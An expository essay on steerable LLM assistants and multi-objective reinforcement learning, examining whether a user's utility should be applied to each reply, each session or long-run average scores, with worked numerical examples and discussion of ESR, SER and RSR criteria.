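# Whether an assistant user's utility applies to each reply or to the average over many replies

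## Background: steered assistants, attribute scores and a user's utility

A personal assistant built on a large language model answers one person's messages, often many in a row and sometimes over years. Each reply, meaning one complete answer to one message, can combine several qualities, such as brevity, thoroughness, caution and humor. Some of these conflict. A reply that covers every exception, for example, is unlikely to be short. Researchers have therefore built assistants that a user can steer by setting how much of one quality to give up for more of another. This field is called multi-objective alignment. It takes much of its mathematics from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error to pursue several goals together.

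To judge how well a steered assistant serves its user, one needs scores for the attributes of a reply and a utility function that converts those scores into a measure of how good they are for the user. One can apply the function to each reply separately or to the average scores of many replies, and this choice can change which assistant comes out best.

### Scoring a reply on several attributes

An attribute score measures how much of a quality a reply has. Many such scores are based on human ratings. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had annotators read a prompt (the user's message) with several replies and rate each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines for its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), explain what the points mean. For coherence, a reply gets a 4 if it is clear and self-consistent throughout, a 3 if it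 is confusing in a place or two, and a 0 if nobody could extract a sensible message from it.

People cannot rate every reply that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, that takes a message and a reply and returns a score. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *One Model for All*. It starts from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one reply to the other. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero and no ceiling. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) used a helpfulness model of this kind, estimated from 500 test prompts that its scores ran from about −25 to 11, and rescaled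 them to the range from 0 to 1.

Some attributes can be scored without a learned judge. For mathematics questions, Kim and colleagues scored brevity with a formula. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus its length in tokens (words or word fragments) divided by 256. A correct answer scores 0.75 at 64 tokens and 0.25 at 192. If wrong answers were also scored by length, a model could get nearly full marks for very short nonsense.

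A reply's scores on all the attributes form its score vector. A higher score on an attribute is not always better. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a study of language models as judges, the instructions to the judge describe complexity and verbosity as properties of a reply, not as targets to maximise, and relate verbosity to the amount of detail the user asked for. Anyone who treats brevity as a good has to define its score so that a higher number is an improvement, other things being equal.

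### Policies and weight vectors

A language model builds its reply to a message token by token. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can get different replies. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping that gives a probability for each available action in any situation. For an assistant, the situation is the message plus the reply so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is in effect a probability distribution over whole replies.

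A weight vector steers the policy. It holds one nonnegative number per attribute, and the numbers add up to 1. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the vector into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". To make the model respond to these weights, their training procedure draws a weight vector, puts it in front of a message and has the model generate a reply. Reward models then score the finished reply on each attribute. The procedure adds up the scores, each multiplied by its weight, and adjusts the model to make replies with a high total more likely under that weight vector. As training proceeds, it more often draws the weight vectors on which the current model performs worst.

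One of their test prompts asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk and other game and praised hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave much the same list but told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Most of this effect comes from training. On a pair of attributes left out of its training, the steered model's range of behaviour was still four to five times as wide as the base model's when both had the same line in the prompt.

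Kim and colleagues instead obtain a separate policy for each of a few well-chosen weight vectors, so that at least one is nearly optimal for each user. Several groups fine-tune a copy of the model for each attribute, making it an expert that scores high on that attribute alone, and then blend the experts' parameters in proportion to the weights. Whatever the method, steering is limited by the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs from which no attribute can improve without a loss in another. Along the front, for example, a more thorough assistant is also a less brief one.

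Equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in behaviour. Kim and colleagues asked a steered model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The reply at equal weights nearly duplicated the one at (0, 1), while weights of about (0.70, 0.30) produced a clearly different answer. They point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set (0.75, 0.25) and still get unintended behaviour. The weights steer the model, but they can be a poor description of what the user wants.

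### Linear, concave and convex utility

The utility function, u, describes what the user wants. It turns a score vector into one number for how good that vector is for the user. Hayes and colleagues treat most utility functions as increasing, meaning that utility goes up if one attribute goes up and none goes down. Increasing functions can still have many different shapes.

A linear utility u is a weighted sum of attribute scores, such as 0.5 × brevity + 0.5 × thoroughness, so each extra point of an attribute adds the same utility whatever its current score. A user who pays by the token has linear utility in length, because cutting a hundred tokens saves the same amount of money whether the reply is long or short.

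With concave utility, each further point is worth less than the last. Someone who asks about a new medicine gains a lot from the first warning in the reply and very little from the twelfth. For example, if utility is the square root of a score from 0 to 10, the first point adds 1 to utility and the tenth adds about 0.16.

When utility is convex, each further point is worth more than the last. A programmer who needs a script to move a database gets little from one that handles half the tables and a lot from the last additions that make it complete. If utility is the square of the score, the first point adds 1 and the tenth adds 19.

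Utility over whole score vectors is concave if, for any two vectors a and b, the vector halfway between them is worth at least as much as the average of their utilities, so that u((a + b)/2) ≥ (u(a) + u(b))/2. It is convex if the reverse inequality always holds, and linear if the two sides are always equal. Many users' utility will be none of the three. A person in a hurry might have concave utility in thoroughness but convex utility in brevity, because only a reply short enough to fit on a locked phone screen is of real use.

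Work on steering language models mostly assumes linear utility for a practical reason. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum reduces the problem to one with a single reward, for which good algorithms exist. They add that the sum may not produce the behaviour people intend, and that non-linear functions represent people's utility more accurately but require harder algorithms. Hayes and colleagues regard linear utility as natural where each objective is a quantity of goods with a market price, but brevity and thoroughness have none. Both groups argue from how preferences could look, and neither measured the utility functions of people who use assistants, so the shape for any given user remains a matter of judgement.

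### Why a steered model has a spread of scores

The expected value of a score, written E[r], is the average score over all the replies a policy might give, weighted by each reply's probability. If a policy's replies score 9 half the time and 1 the other half, its expected score is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, although none of its replies scores 5.

Real assistants have a spread of this sort even when their weights stay the same. Part of it comes from the messages, since a question about a train time and a question about a tax return call for very different amounts of detail. The rest comes from the random sampling of tokens. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that, on creative tasks, repeated draws from the same model with the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in output quality and about 34% of the variance in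 output quantity.

The scores do not always follow a bell curve either. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) generated 1,024 replies to each of nine school mathematics problems and plotted the reward model's scores. The scores formed two humps for each problem, and the same pattern appeared with all three reward models tested. Where both humps are sizeable, the average falls between them, at a score that comparatively few replies get. The researchers suspect that reward models separate replies into two groups because they are trained on preferred and rejected ones. If so, the humps reflect the reward model more than the replies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses larger samples, with 8,192 replies to each of four prompts. There too, the scores can depart from a bell curve, even one matched to each prompt's mean and variance. Two prompts with the same mean and variance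 can therefore differ in how often they produce a very poor reply.

The share of score variance that lies between prompts, rather than among replies to the same prompt, depends on whether reward models or people do the scoring. *Poolwise* (2026) compares six reward models with human raters on HelpSteer2. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores lay between prompts. For the human ratings, the estimate was −0.01, which is practically zero, so nearly all the variation was among replies to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 contains replies from different models, so this variation does not reflect chance alone, but it suggests that a user who gets one reply to a prompt could easily have received a noticeably better or worse one.

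### Terse, exhaustive or balanced

A simple example with made-up numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each reply is scored from 0 to 10 on brevity and on thoroughness, and higher is better. A developer has two expert models, one terse and one exhaustive, and can also produce balanced replies. For simplicity, assume all replies of the same kind get the same scores.

| Kind of reply | Brevity | Thoroughness |
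|---|---|---|
| Terse expert | 9 | 1 |
| Exhaustive expert | 1 | 9 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

The developer can offer the user either an assistant that always gives balanced replies or one that tosses a coin at each message to decide whether the terse expert or the exhaustive expert answers. If the user asks how to descale a coffee machine, the balanced assistant gives the steps and the main warning in a paragraph. The coin-tossing assistant gives either six words on vinegar or three pages that include the chemistry of limescale.

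Over many messages, the even mix averages 5 on brevity and 5 on thoroughness, one point above the balanced assistant on each. But its user never receives a reply that scores 5 on both. Whether the mix or the balanced assistant serves this user better depends on the shape of the user's utility function and on whether it applies to single replies or to averages.

Published evaluations of steering methods don't help with this choice, because they report averages. Lee and colleagues define a model's performance on an attribute as its expected score over prompts and replies, and trace the front using eleven weight vectors. *MATO* (2026) moves the weight between helpfulness and humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and plots the reward on each attribute. In their HelpSteer experiments, Kim and colleagues draw four replies to each of 100 prompts and average the 400 score vectors into one, which represents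 the policy. Averaging over that many replies is a sensible way to reduce the effect of chance when comparing methods, but it also hides the difference between a policy that scores (5, 5) on every reply and one that alternates between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

The training method of He and colleagues is designed for users who want to trade, say, helpfulness against conciseness. It penalises the model when its score vector, averaged over prompts, is too far from the user's preference vector. That penalty would be the same for the steady policy and the alternating one.

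If the user's utility is a weighted sum of attribute scores, averaging the scores first loses nothing important, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. Kim and colleagues write their objective both ways in one line. With a concave or convex utility function, the average utility can differ from the utility of the average scores. The user reads one reply at a time, and a point on a plot of averages doesn't show what is in that reply.

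## Where the utility function is applied: reply, session or long-run average

A developer who knows a user's utility function still has to decide whether to apply it to the scores of a single reply, the average scores of a session (a run of related replies to one user, such as a conversation), or the average scores of all the assistant's replies. The choice matters for the coin-tossing assistant, because each of its replies scores (9, 1) or (1, 9), but its long-run average is (5, 5).

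### Three criteria

Let r be the score vector of a reply drawn at random from all the replies the assistant might give. For a session of n replies with score vectors r₁ to rₙ, let r̄ be their average, (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n. The same function u then gives three criteria:

- The per-reply criterion is E[u(r)]: apply u to each reply, then average the results.
- The session criterion is E[u(r̄)]: average the scores within each session, apply u to that average, then average over sessions.
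- The average-level criterion is u(E[r]): average the scores over all replies, then apply u once.

The three criteria differ in how far a surplus of an attribute in one reply can compensate the user for a shortfall in another. Under the session criterion, a very thorough reply can make up for a thin one in the same conversation, but not for a thin one next month. Under the average-level criterion, it can make up for either. Under the per-reply criterion, a good reply still offsets a bad one in the final average, but u is applied to each reply first, so the average includes the full loss of utility from the bad one.

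These definitions assume that all sessions are equally long. If they aren't, the average over sessions can differ from the average over replies. Suppose one session is a single reply that scores (9, 1) and another has nine replies that each score (1, 9). The average over the two sessions is (5, 5), but the average over the ten replies is (1.8, 8.2). Comparisons of the criteria on real conversations should weight each session by its length, to separate this effect from the effect of where the utility function is applied.

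### ESR, SER and RSR

Reinforcement learning has its own names for these criteria, which refer to episodes and their returns. An episode is one complete run of a task, and its return is the sum of the reward vectors from that run. Many papers also discount later rewards so that they count for less. The function u scalarises a vector, meaning that it turns the vector into a single number.

The terms scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) go back to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). SER averages the returns of many episodes and then applies the utility function u, while ESR applies u to each episode's return before averaging. SER was the standard approach at the time, and Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used ESR.

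They showed with a small example that the choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking. In a version reduced to a single reward, an agent can take a sure (1, 1) or a gamble that pays (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and utility is the product of the two numbers. SER applies utility to the gamble's average, (1.5, 1.5), so the gamble is worth 2.25 and beats the sure option, which is worth 1. ESR applies utility to each outcome before averaging, so the gamble is worth 0, because both outcomes contain a zero, and the sure option wins.

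Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé presented *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for the expected utility of the return* at a workshop in 2018. Later papers credit ESR to it, including *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022). The 2018 paper's algorithm, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), adds the rewards an agent has already received to those still to come before applying u to the total.

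*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), which applies u to the reward vector of each step and adds up the results. How these options apply to an assistant depends on what counts as an episode.

| Episode | ESR | SER | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Per-reply criterion | Average-level criterion | No useful meaning, since a single token has no attribute scores |
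| One session, with each reply as a step | Session criterion | Average-level criterion | Per-reply criterion |

A result about "ESR" may therefore concern single replies or whole conversations, and the reader has to check which. SER applies the utility function to the long-run average in both cases. Returns are sums, while the criteria above use averages. If all episodes have the same length, switching between the two only changes the units, provided that u is rescaled to match. For example, a user who needs an average thoroughness of 4 over ten replies needs a total of 40.

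### When the criteria agree, and which way they differ

If u is linear, averaging before applying u gives the same result as averaging after. For u(r) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where the subscripts here stand for attributes, E[u(r)] = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂] + … = u(E[r]). The same holds within a session, so the session criterion equals the other two.

If the utility function u is concave, Jensen's inequality shows that the per-reply value, E[u(r)], can't exceed the average-level value, u(m), where m = E[r] is the average score vector. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so some linear function plus a constant, ℓ, equals u at m and is at least as large as u everywhere else. Since u(r) ≤ ℓ(r) for every reply, averaging both sides gives E[u(r)] ≤ E[ℓ(r)]. Because ℓ is linear apart from a constant, E[ℓ(r)] = ℓ(m) = u(m).

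The session criterion lies between them. Within any one session, the average of u over the replies is at most u(r̄), by the argument just given. Applying the argument again to the spread of r̄ across sessions gives the full chain:

E[u(r)] ≤ E[u(r̄)] ≤ u(E[r])

When thoroughness varies between replies, applying a concave utility function to each reply and averaging the results gives a lower value than applying the function to the average thoroughness. A convex function gives a higher value. Suppose an assistant's thoroughness is 1 half the time and 9 the other half, so the average is 5. If utility is the square root of thoroughness, the per-reply value is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the average-level value is √5, about 2.24. If utility is the square of thoroughness, the per-reply value is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 and the average-level value is 5² = 25. Economists call a person with concave utility risk-averse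 and a person with convex utility risk-seeking, and Hayes, Reymond and colleagues use the same two functions to illustrate the terms.

If two assistants have the same gap, both criteria rank them in the same order. The order can change when one assistant's scores vary more than the other's, since an assistant that scores the same on every reply has no gap. For a single attribute with a small spread, the gap is roughly half the variance times the curvature of u at the mean, so doubling the spread makes the gap about four times as large.

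Some natural utility functions, such as the product in the survey's example, are neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to them. For two scores x and y, E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y), and the covariance is negative if one score tends to be high when the other is low. In the gamble it is −2.25, which cancels E[x]E[y] entirely. Briefer replies are usually less thorough, so a user whose utility is the product of brevity and thoroughness would also lose from variation across replies.

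Jensen's inequality also biases measurement. If a developer estimates u(E[r]) by applying a concave u to the average score of a few replies, the estimate will on average be too low. Its expected value is the session criterion for sessions with that many replies. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, encounter the same bias when they train policies on recorded data, and they restructure the optimisation so that they never apply the non-linear function to a small-sample average.

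### The coin-tossing assistant under each criterion

In the running example, the terse expert scores (9, 1) on brevity and thoroughness, the exhaustive expert (1, 9), and the balanced assistant (4, 4). Suppose the user's utility is u = log(brevity) + log(thoroughness), which equals the logarithm of the product of the two scores. This function is concave and drops steeply as either score approaches zero.

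A terse reply and an exhaustive one are each worth log 9 (about 2.20 in natural logarithms), so the even mix has a per-reply value of log 9. Its average scores are (5, 5), so its average-level value is log 25 (about 3.22). The balanced assistant's value is log 16 (about 2.77) under both criteria because its replies don't vary. It therefore has a higher value than the mix if utility applies to each reply, but a lower one if utility applies to the average.

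The session criterion depends on session length and on when the assistant tosses the coin. If it tosses once at the start of each session and keeps that expert throughout, every session averages (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the value remains log 9. If it tosses at every reply, some of the imbalance cancels out within the session. With two replies per session, half the sessions average (5, 5) and the other half average (9, 1) or (1, 9), so the value is log 15, just below the balanced assistant's. With three replies, the chance that one expert writes them all falls to one in four, and the value rises to about log 18.3.

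| Assistant | Per-reply | Session of three replies | Average-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always balanced | log 16 | log 16 | log 16 |
| Coin toss at every reply | log 9 | about log 18.3 | log 25 |
| Coin toss once per session | log 9 | log 9 | log 25 |

The value is about log 23.3 at ten replies per session and approaches log 25 as sessions grow longer. The session criterion can therefore match either of the others, depending on how much the replies within a session differ.

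Kim, Suh and colleagues use the same three vectors in a two-step decision problem where the first step gives no reward and the second offers a choice of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). They show that under SER the best possible mixture is an even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9). This follows because the two average scores add up to at most 10, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Under ESR the best policy always takes (4, 4).

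The balanced reply never has the highest weighted sum in this example. With weight w on brevity, the terse reply scores 1 + 8w and the exhaustive one 9 − 8w. The larger of these is at least 5 for every w, while the balanced reply always scores 4. A developer who only adjusts the weights would therefore never find the assistant that this user likes best under the per-reply criterion.

The criteria also require different amounts of information about the user. The average-level criterion requires only the user's ranking of score vectors, because u is applied once, after the scores are averaged. The per-reply and session criteria average utilities, so they also depend on the sizes of the differences in utility, and the ranking doesn't show how much the user dislikes a bad reply. Suppose the steady assistant scores (4, 4) on every reply, while an erratic one scores (9, 9) on half its replies and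 (1, 1) on the rest. The product of the two scores and the logarithm of that product rank all score vectors in the same order, so with either as u, the erratic assistant wins on average levels, with (5, 5) against (4, 4). Under the per-reply criterion, the erratic assistant wins if u is the product, with an average of 41 against 16, but loses if u is the logarithm, with log 9 against log 16.

### Utility on several timescales at once

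So far we have assumed that the user has one utility function and considered only where to apply it. Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can involve several utility functions, each on its own timescale, and that existing methods force a choice between them.

Their main example is a small company with three workers and three daily tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. One large dose can harm a worker on the same day, while moderate doses can add up to harm over a month and small ones over years. The response to a dose typically follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Daily harm fits RSR, with a day as a step. Monthly harm fits ESR, with a 30-day schedule as an episode, and long-term harm fits SER.

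In the numerical version, a worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.60 or 0.20), plus random noise. Utility falls off around a dose of 25 for a day and around 400 for a month. These two limits can conflict. Ignoring the noise, the most skilled worker takes in 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is within the daily limit, but 525 units over thirty days, which is well above the monthly limit.

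Mertens and colleagues then trained a policy for each criterion, using an algorithm suited to it. For ESR they used EUPG. For SER they used NLPPO, which adapts a common reinforcement learning method to apply u to predicted average returns. For RSR they used SFDQN, which learns from daily rewards to which u has already been applied. For the combination of all three timescales they used MONES, an evolution strategy that tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those with the highest product of the three utilities. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

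Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skill. Under ESR they rotated, and all three ended the month near the exposure limit of 400, though they sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER policy rotated the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled one with far more exposure. The combined policy put that worker on the most toxic task even more often.

In this last result, adding timescales did not protect every worker. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the product of utilities may let the policy do well for one or two workers and neglect the rest. The S-shaped curve probably contributes, because a worker already far over the limit loses little utility from a further dose. They conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection.

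The paper calls its experiments an illustrative proof of concept, which seems right. The four algorithms differ in more than their criterion, and with three seeds it's hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from training. The paper also describes the RSR schedule inconsistently, first as averse to switching and later as one of the switching policies that keep everyone safe. But the argument for several timescales doesn't depend on these runs, because the 17.5 units a day and 525 a month are enough to show that a schedule can pass a daily test and fail a monthly one.

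An assistant's user could easily be in a similar position. Someone with a monthly token allowance cares about average length. The same person may need every answer about drug interactions to be complete, and may lose patience after the third long explanation in one conversation. A single criterion would not capture all three concerns.

RSR may seem to conflict with the overview by Vamplew and colleagues, who write that u "can not be applied to the reward received on each time-step" and should be applied to the accumulated return. Vamplew also co-wrote the timescale paper, and he and his colleagues note in a footnote that the overview simplifies some aspects of the field. This is therefore not really a dispute between opposing groups of researchers, but the two statements still need reconciling.

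Hayes, Reymond and colleagues explain the rule by noting that a non-linear function doesn't distribute over a sum. In a session with one terse and one exhaustive reply, the utilities of the two replies add up to log 9 + log 9 = log 81, while the utility of the total scores, (10, 10), is log 100. An algorithm that adds up step utilities therefore maximises the right quantity if the user's utility depends on each reply, but the wrong one if it depends on the total.

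The rule is correct if utility is already defined over the whole episode, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to define it that way. How the rule applies also depends on where the episode ends. If the episode is a single reply, that reply's score vector is the accumulated return, so the rule allows u to apply to it.

### Curvature at both levels

Kim, Suh and colleagues propose a framework called Aggregation–Expectation–Transformation (AET), which allows non-linear functions both before and after averaging. Its objective is G(E[F(R)]), where R is the total score vector of an episode. F turns R into one or more utilities, E averages them over episodes, and G combines the averages into a single number. F can be almost any smooth function, but G must be concave.

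If F and G are both linear, the objective is a weighted sum. If only G is non-linear, it is SER, and if only F is non-linear, it is ESR. If both are non-linear, the objective can express preferences that neither SER nor ESR captures alone.

One such preference combines a convex F with a concave G. A user might want each reply to be either very short or very complete, but want some of each over time. If F squares each score, the terse reply becomes (81, 1), the exhaustive one (1, 81) and the balanced one (16, 16). If G adds the two numbers, the balanced assistant gets 32 and each expert gets 82, as does any mixture of the experts, so the even mix has no advantage over either expert alone. With the concave G = log + log, the even mix averages (41, 41) and scores log 1681, more than either expert alone (log 81) or the balanced assistant (log 256).

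Kim, Suh and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that earns separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. With a convex F and a linear G, the robot committed to the same direction in every run. When they made G concave, it still committed to one direction per run, but the direction varied between runs, with one in 67% of them and the other in 33%.

They also define a family of objectives that moves gradually from ESR to SER as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. They tested these objectives on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers in shifts of 50 steps. Over 100 shifts, the ESR policy served both groups in every shift. The SER policy served one group in some shifts and the other group in the rest, so it balanced the groups only on average. Policies for intermediate values of α mixed the two patterns.

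Apart from constants, F raises each score to the power α. In the running example, the even mix and the balanced assistant tie at α = 0.5, because the mix averages (√9 + √1)/2 = 2 on each attribute and the balanced assistant has √4 = 2. The balanced assistant is better when α is below 0.5, and the mix is better when it is above. The choice between the criteria can therefore be a matter of degree, although a developer would still have to find out which α fits a given user.

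### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

A sceptic could object that all of this depends on how the attributes are labelled. If a developer adds the attribute "satisfaction with this reply" to the score vector and sets it equal to u(r), its long-run average is E[u(r)], which is the per-reply criterion. A developer who looks only at averages can therefore respect the user's view of single replies by averaging one more number.

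The construction works, and Mertens and colleagues use it for successor features, a reinforcement learning method that adds up the features of each step and then takes a weighted sum. To get RSR with a non-linear u, they add the utility of each step as an extra feature with a weight of 1. They note that SER and ESR in general don't fit into this method, because it allows only linear combinations of the summed features.

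A more general result also supports the objection. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms for stating what an agent should achieve. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compare whole rankings, not just the best policy, because training often fails to reach the best policy and a correct ranking still helps training. Two of the 17 are Outer and Inner Multi-Objective RL, which correspond to SER and ESR respectively. Mertens and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the outer form can express every ranking that the inner form can. The designer is free to choose the reward dimensions, and adding the satisfaction attribute relies on this freedom.

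The reverse doesn't hold, as the running example proves. Suppose a function f assigns a value to each reply. An even mix of the terse and exhaustive replies then gets the average of their values, which can't exceed the larger of the two. So no per-reply criterion can rank the coin-tossing assistant above both of its experts. The average-level criterion does, with log 25 against log 9.

Kim, Suh and colleagues rewrite a session utility as a sum over replies by crediting each step with the amount it adds to the utility of the running total. These credits add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode, so ordinary algorithms can work with them. But the credit for a reply now depends on the replies before it. An exhaustive reply gets a credit of log 9, about 2.20, at the start of a session, and log 100 − log 9, about 2.41, after a terse reply. Replies therefore still can't be judged individually,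 and the assistant has to keep track of the scores so far.

The sceptic is right that the two criteria are compatible as theories of value. A person can accept the average-level formula without believing that a thorough reply today makes up for a thin one yesterday, as long as satisfaction is among the things they average. The formula is also the more flexible of the two, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms they compare are too hard to optimise in general. They find none that is both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

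The ranking of the two assistants depends on which quantities are averaged, and the objection doesn't specify them. Applying u to average brevity and average thoroughness ranks the mix higher, while averaging satisfaction ranks the balanced assistant higher. Both calculations have the form u(E[r]), with a different r and a different u, so the original disagreement is now about which attributes to use. No theorem about expressive power can settle it, because such theorems establish which rankings a formula can produce, not which ranking a particular user has.

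The relabelling also requires data that the usual averages don't contain, because average scores of (5, 5) are consistent with an average satisfaction of either log 25 or log 9. A developer who wants to include satisfaction has to calculate it or ask the user for it for each reply, before averaging.

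## Whether repeated use by one person makes the average the right measure

One argument for judging a personal assistant by its average attribute levels is that one person may use it thousands of times, so good and bad luck even out and the user gets the average. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning often give a version of this argument when they explain when to choose SER, which applies u to the average outcome, over ESR, which applies u to each outcome.

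### The argument and its premises

The full argument has three premises:

1. One person uses the assistant many times.
2. Over many uses, the average scores this person receives come close to the expected scores, E[r].
3. The person's utility depends on the total or average of the scores, and not on how they are spread over the replies.

If all three premises hold, the assistant is worth u(E[r]) to this person. The first supports the second, but neither supports the third.

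Roijers and colleagues included the third premise when they introduced the two criteria in 2013. They consider SER appropriate when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". They recommend ESR if the policy will run only a few times or the return does not accumulate. By this rule, a developer should judge an assistant reply by reply if its scores don't accumulate for the user, even if the user relies on it every day.

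Their examples make the rule less clear because they illustrate accumulation with a single user who uses the policy each time, and its absence with a different user in each episode. A reader could conclude that having one user is enough for utility to accumulate, but the argument holds only if that user's utility depends on the sum of the replies' scores. Ten replies that each score 4 for thoroughness total 40 points, and so do five that score 8 and five that score 0, but few users would find the two sets equally good.

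The average can also be the right measure when there are many users, if one party bears all the costs. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits videos on its own servers and cares about average power consumption. The videos may belong to many customers, but the company pays the whole electricity bill.

### How later papers state the conditions

Some later papers keep both conditions. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, recommend SER if a policy will run several times and the average return over those runs determines utility. Mertens and colleagues call SER natural when the same policy runs many times and the decision maker "mainly cares about aggregate performance". *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes both of the original conditions. Its own rule also requires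 both many evaluations and the goal of maximising their aggregated performance. However, its name for the contrast, "many-time versus one-time philosophy", refers only to the number of uses.

Other papers omit the second condition. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes SER as the criterion for utility "considered over multiple executions". Kim, Suh and colleagues cite the 2013 survey for the view that SER suits repeated execution and ESR suits single-shot deployment, without mentioning accumulation. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) first distinguishes between caring about a single execution and caring about the average, but then justifies SER by its agents' repeated interaction. Even Rădulescu and colleagues omit the condition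 in one example, where people play several quests of an online game with the same team, and the paper infers from this alone that the players care about expected returns.

The omission does little harm in papers about how to optimise an already chosen criterion. It is more serious for a developer choosing a criterion for a personal assistant. Personal assistants are meant for repeated use, so a developer who followed the shortened rule would always choose the average-level criterion.

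### The commuter and the patient

Repeated use alone doesn't make the average the right measure, as an example from Hayes and colleagues shows. They describe someone who commutes to work every day. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can sometimes be late because the early days "compensate", and SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, ESR is appropriate. The commuter travels equally often in both cases, so the choice of criterion depends on whether the employer lets early days make up for late ones.

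Even with the flexible employer, the right measure depends on what accumulates. A commuter who is one minute late on four days and ten minutes early on the fifth is 1.2 minutes early on average. An employer who wants staff to be "usually on time" would still object, because the number of punctual days matters to that employer, and average travel time is a poor substitute for it. Ding and colleagues use a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling. The average fits that goal better, since shorter journeys on other days offset an hour lost to an accident.

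Rădulescu and colleagues describe a commuter who must keep to a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time, and they assign this person SER "for the month". In their example, a taxi costs 20 for a person travelling alone and a train ticket costs 5. Suppose the commuter makes 20 trips a month, has a budget of 250 and tosses a coin before each trip to choose between taxi and train. The expected cost is exactly 250, which meets the budget under SER. But the commuter overspends in any month with more than ten taxi trips, which happens about 41% of the time. Someone who has to stay within budget every month therefore needs the session criterion, with a month as the session.

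The usual example against using the average is a patient. Roijers and colleagues point out that each patient gets only one episode in which to treat an illness, so a good average over other patients doesn't help if the treatment fails. The number of uses settles which measure is right in this case, because a patient treated once has no set of outcomes to average. It doesn't follow that a person who has many treatments, or reads many replies, should care only about the average.

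### What the law of large numbers establishes

The second premise relies on the law of large numbers. If a user receives many replies whose score vectors r₁, r₂ and so on are drawn independently, the running average of those vectors approaches their expected value, E[r]. If u is continuous at E[r], the utility of the running average therefore approaches u(E[r]).

The law of large numbers also applies to the utilities of the individual replies, u(r₁), u(r₂) and so on, so their average approaches E[u(r)]. Both results hold for the same user and the same replies, so the law gives no reason to prefer one criterion over the other.

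After the user with logarithmic utility has received 1,000 replies from the coin-tossing assistant, average brevity will almost certainly be close to 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the utility of the average scores will be close to log 25. The average utility of the replies will still be log 9, as it was after the first reply. More use makes the utility of the average scores more predictable, but it doesn't close the gap between that utility and the average utility of the replies.

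A defender of the average could argue that a user who picks a setting for the next year is choosing between long-run profiles, so the user's preference between profiles is what the developer needs. This argument would work if the user knew what each profile involved, but someone who accepts an average of (5, 5) may well assume that each reply will score about 5 on both. To find out whether they want the profile itself, the developer has to tell them that half the replies will be six words long and the other half three pages.

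### A test for compensation

Whether the average is the right measure depends on whether a surplus of an attribute in one reply makes up for a shortfall in another. A test would compare two pairs of replies to two messages that matter equally to the user. In the first pair, both replies have the same middling score on the attribute. In the second, one scores higher and the other lower by the same amount. If the user is indifferent between the pairs however large the difference, the surplus fully makes up for the shortfall. If the user prefers the two middling replies, the shortfall reduces utility more than the surplus adds to it, which the average score would not show.

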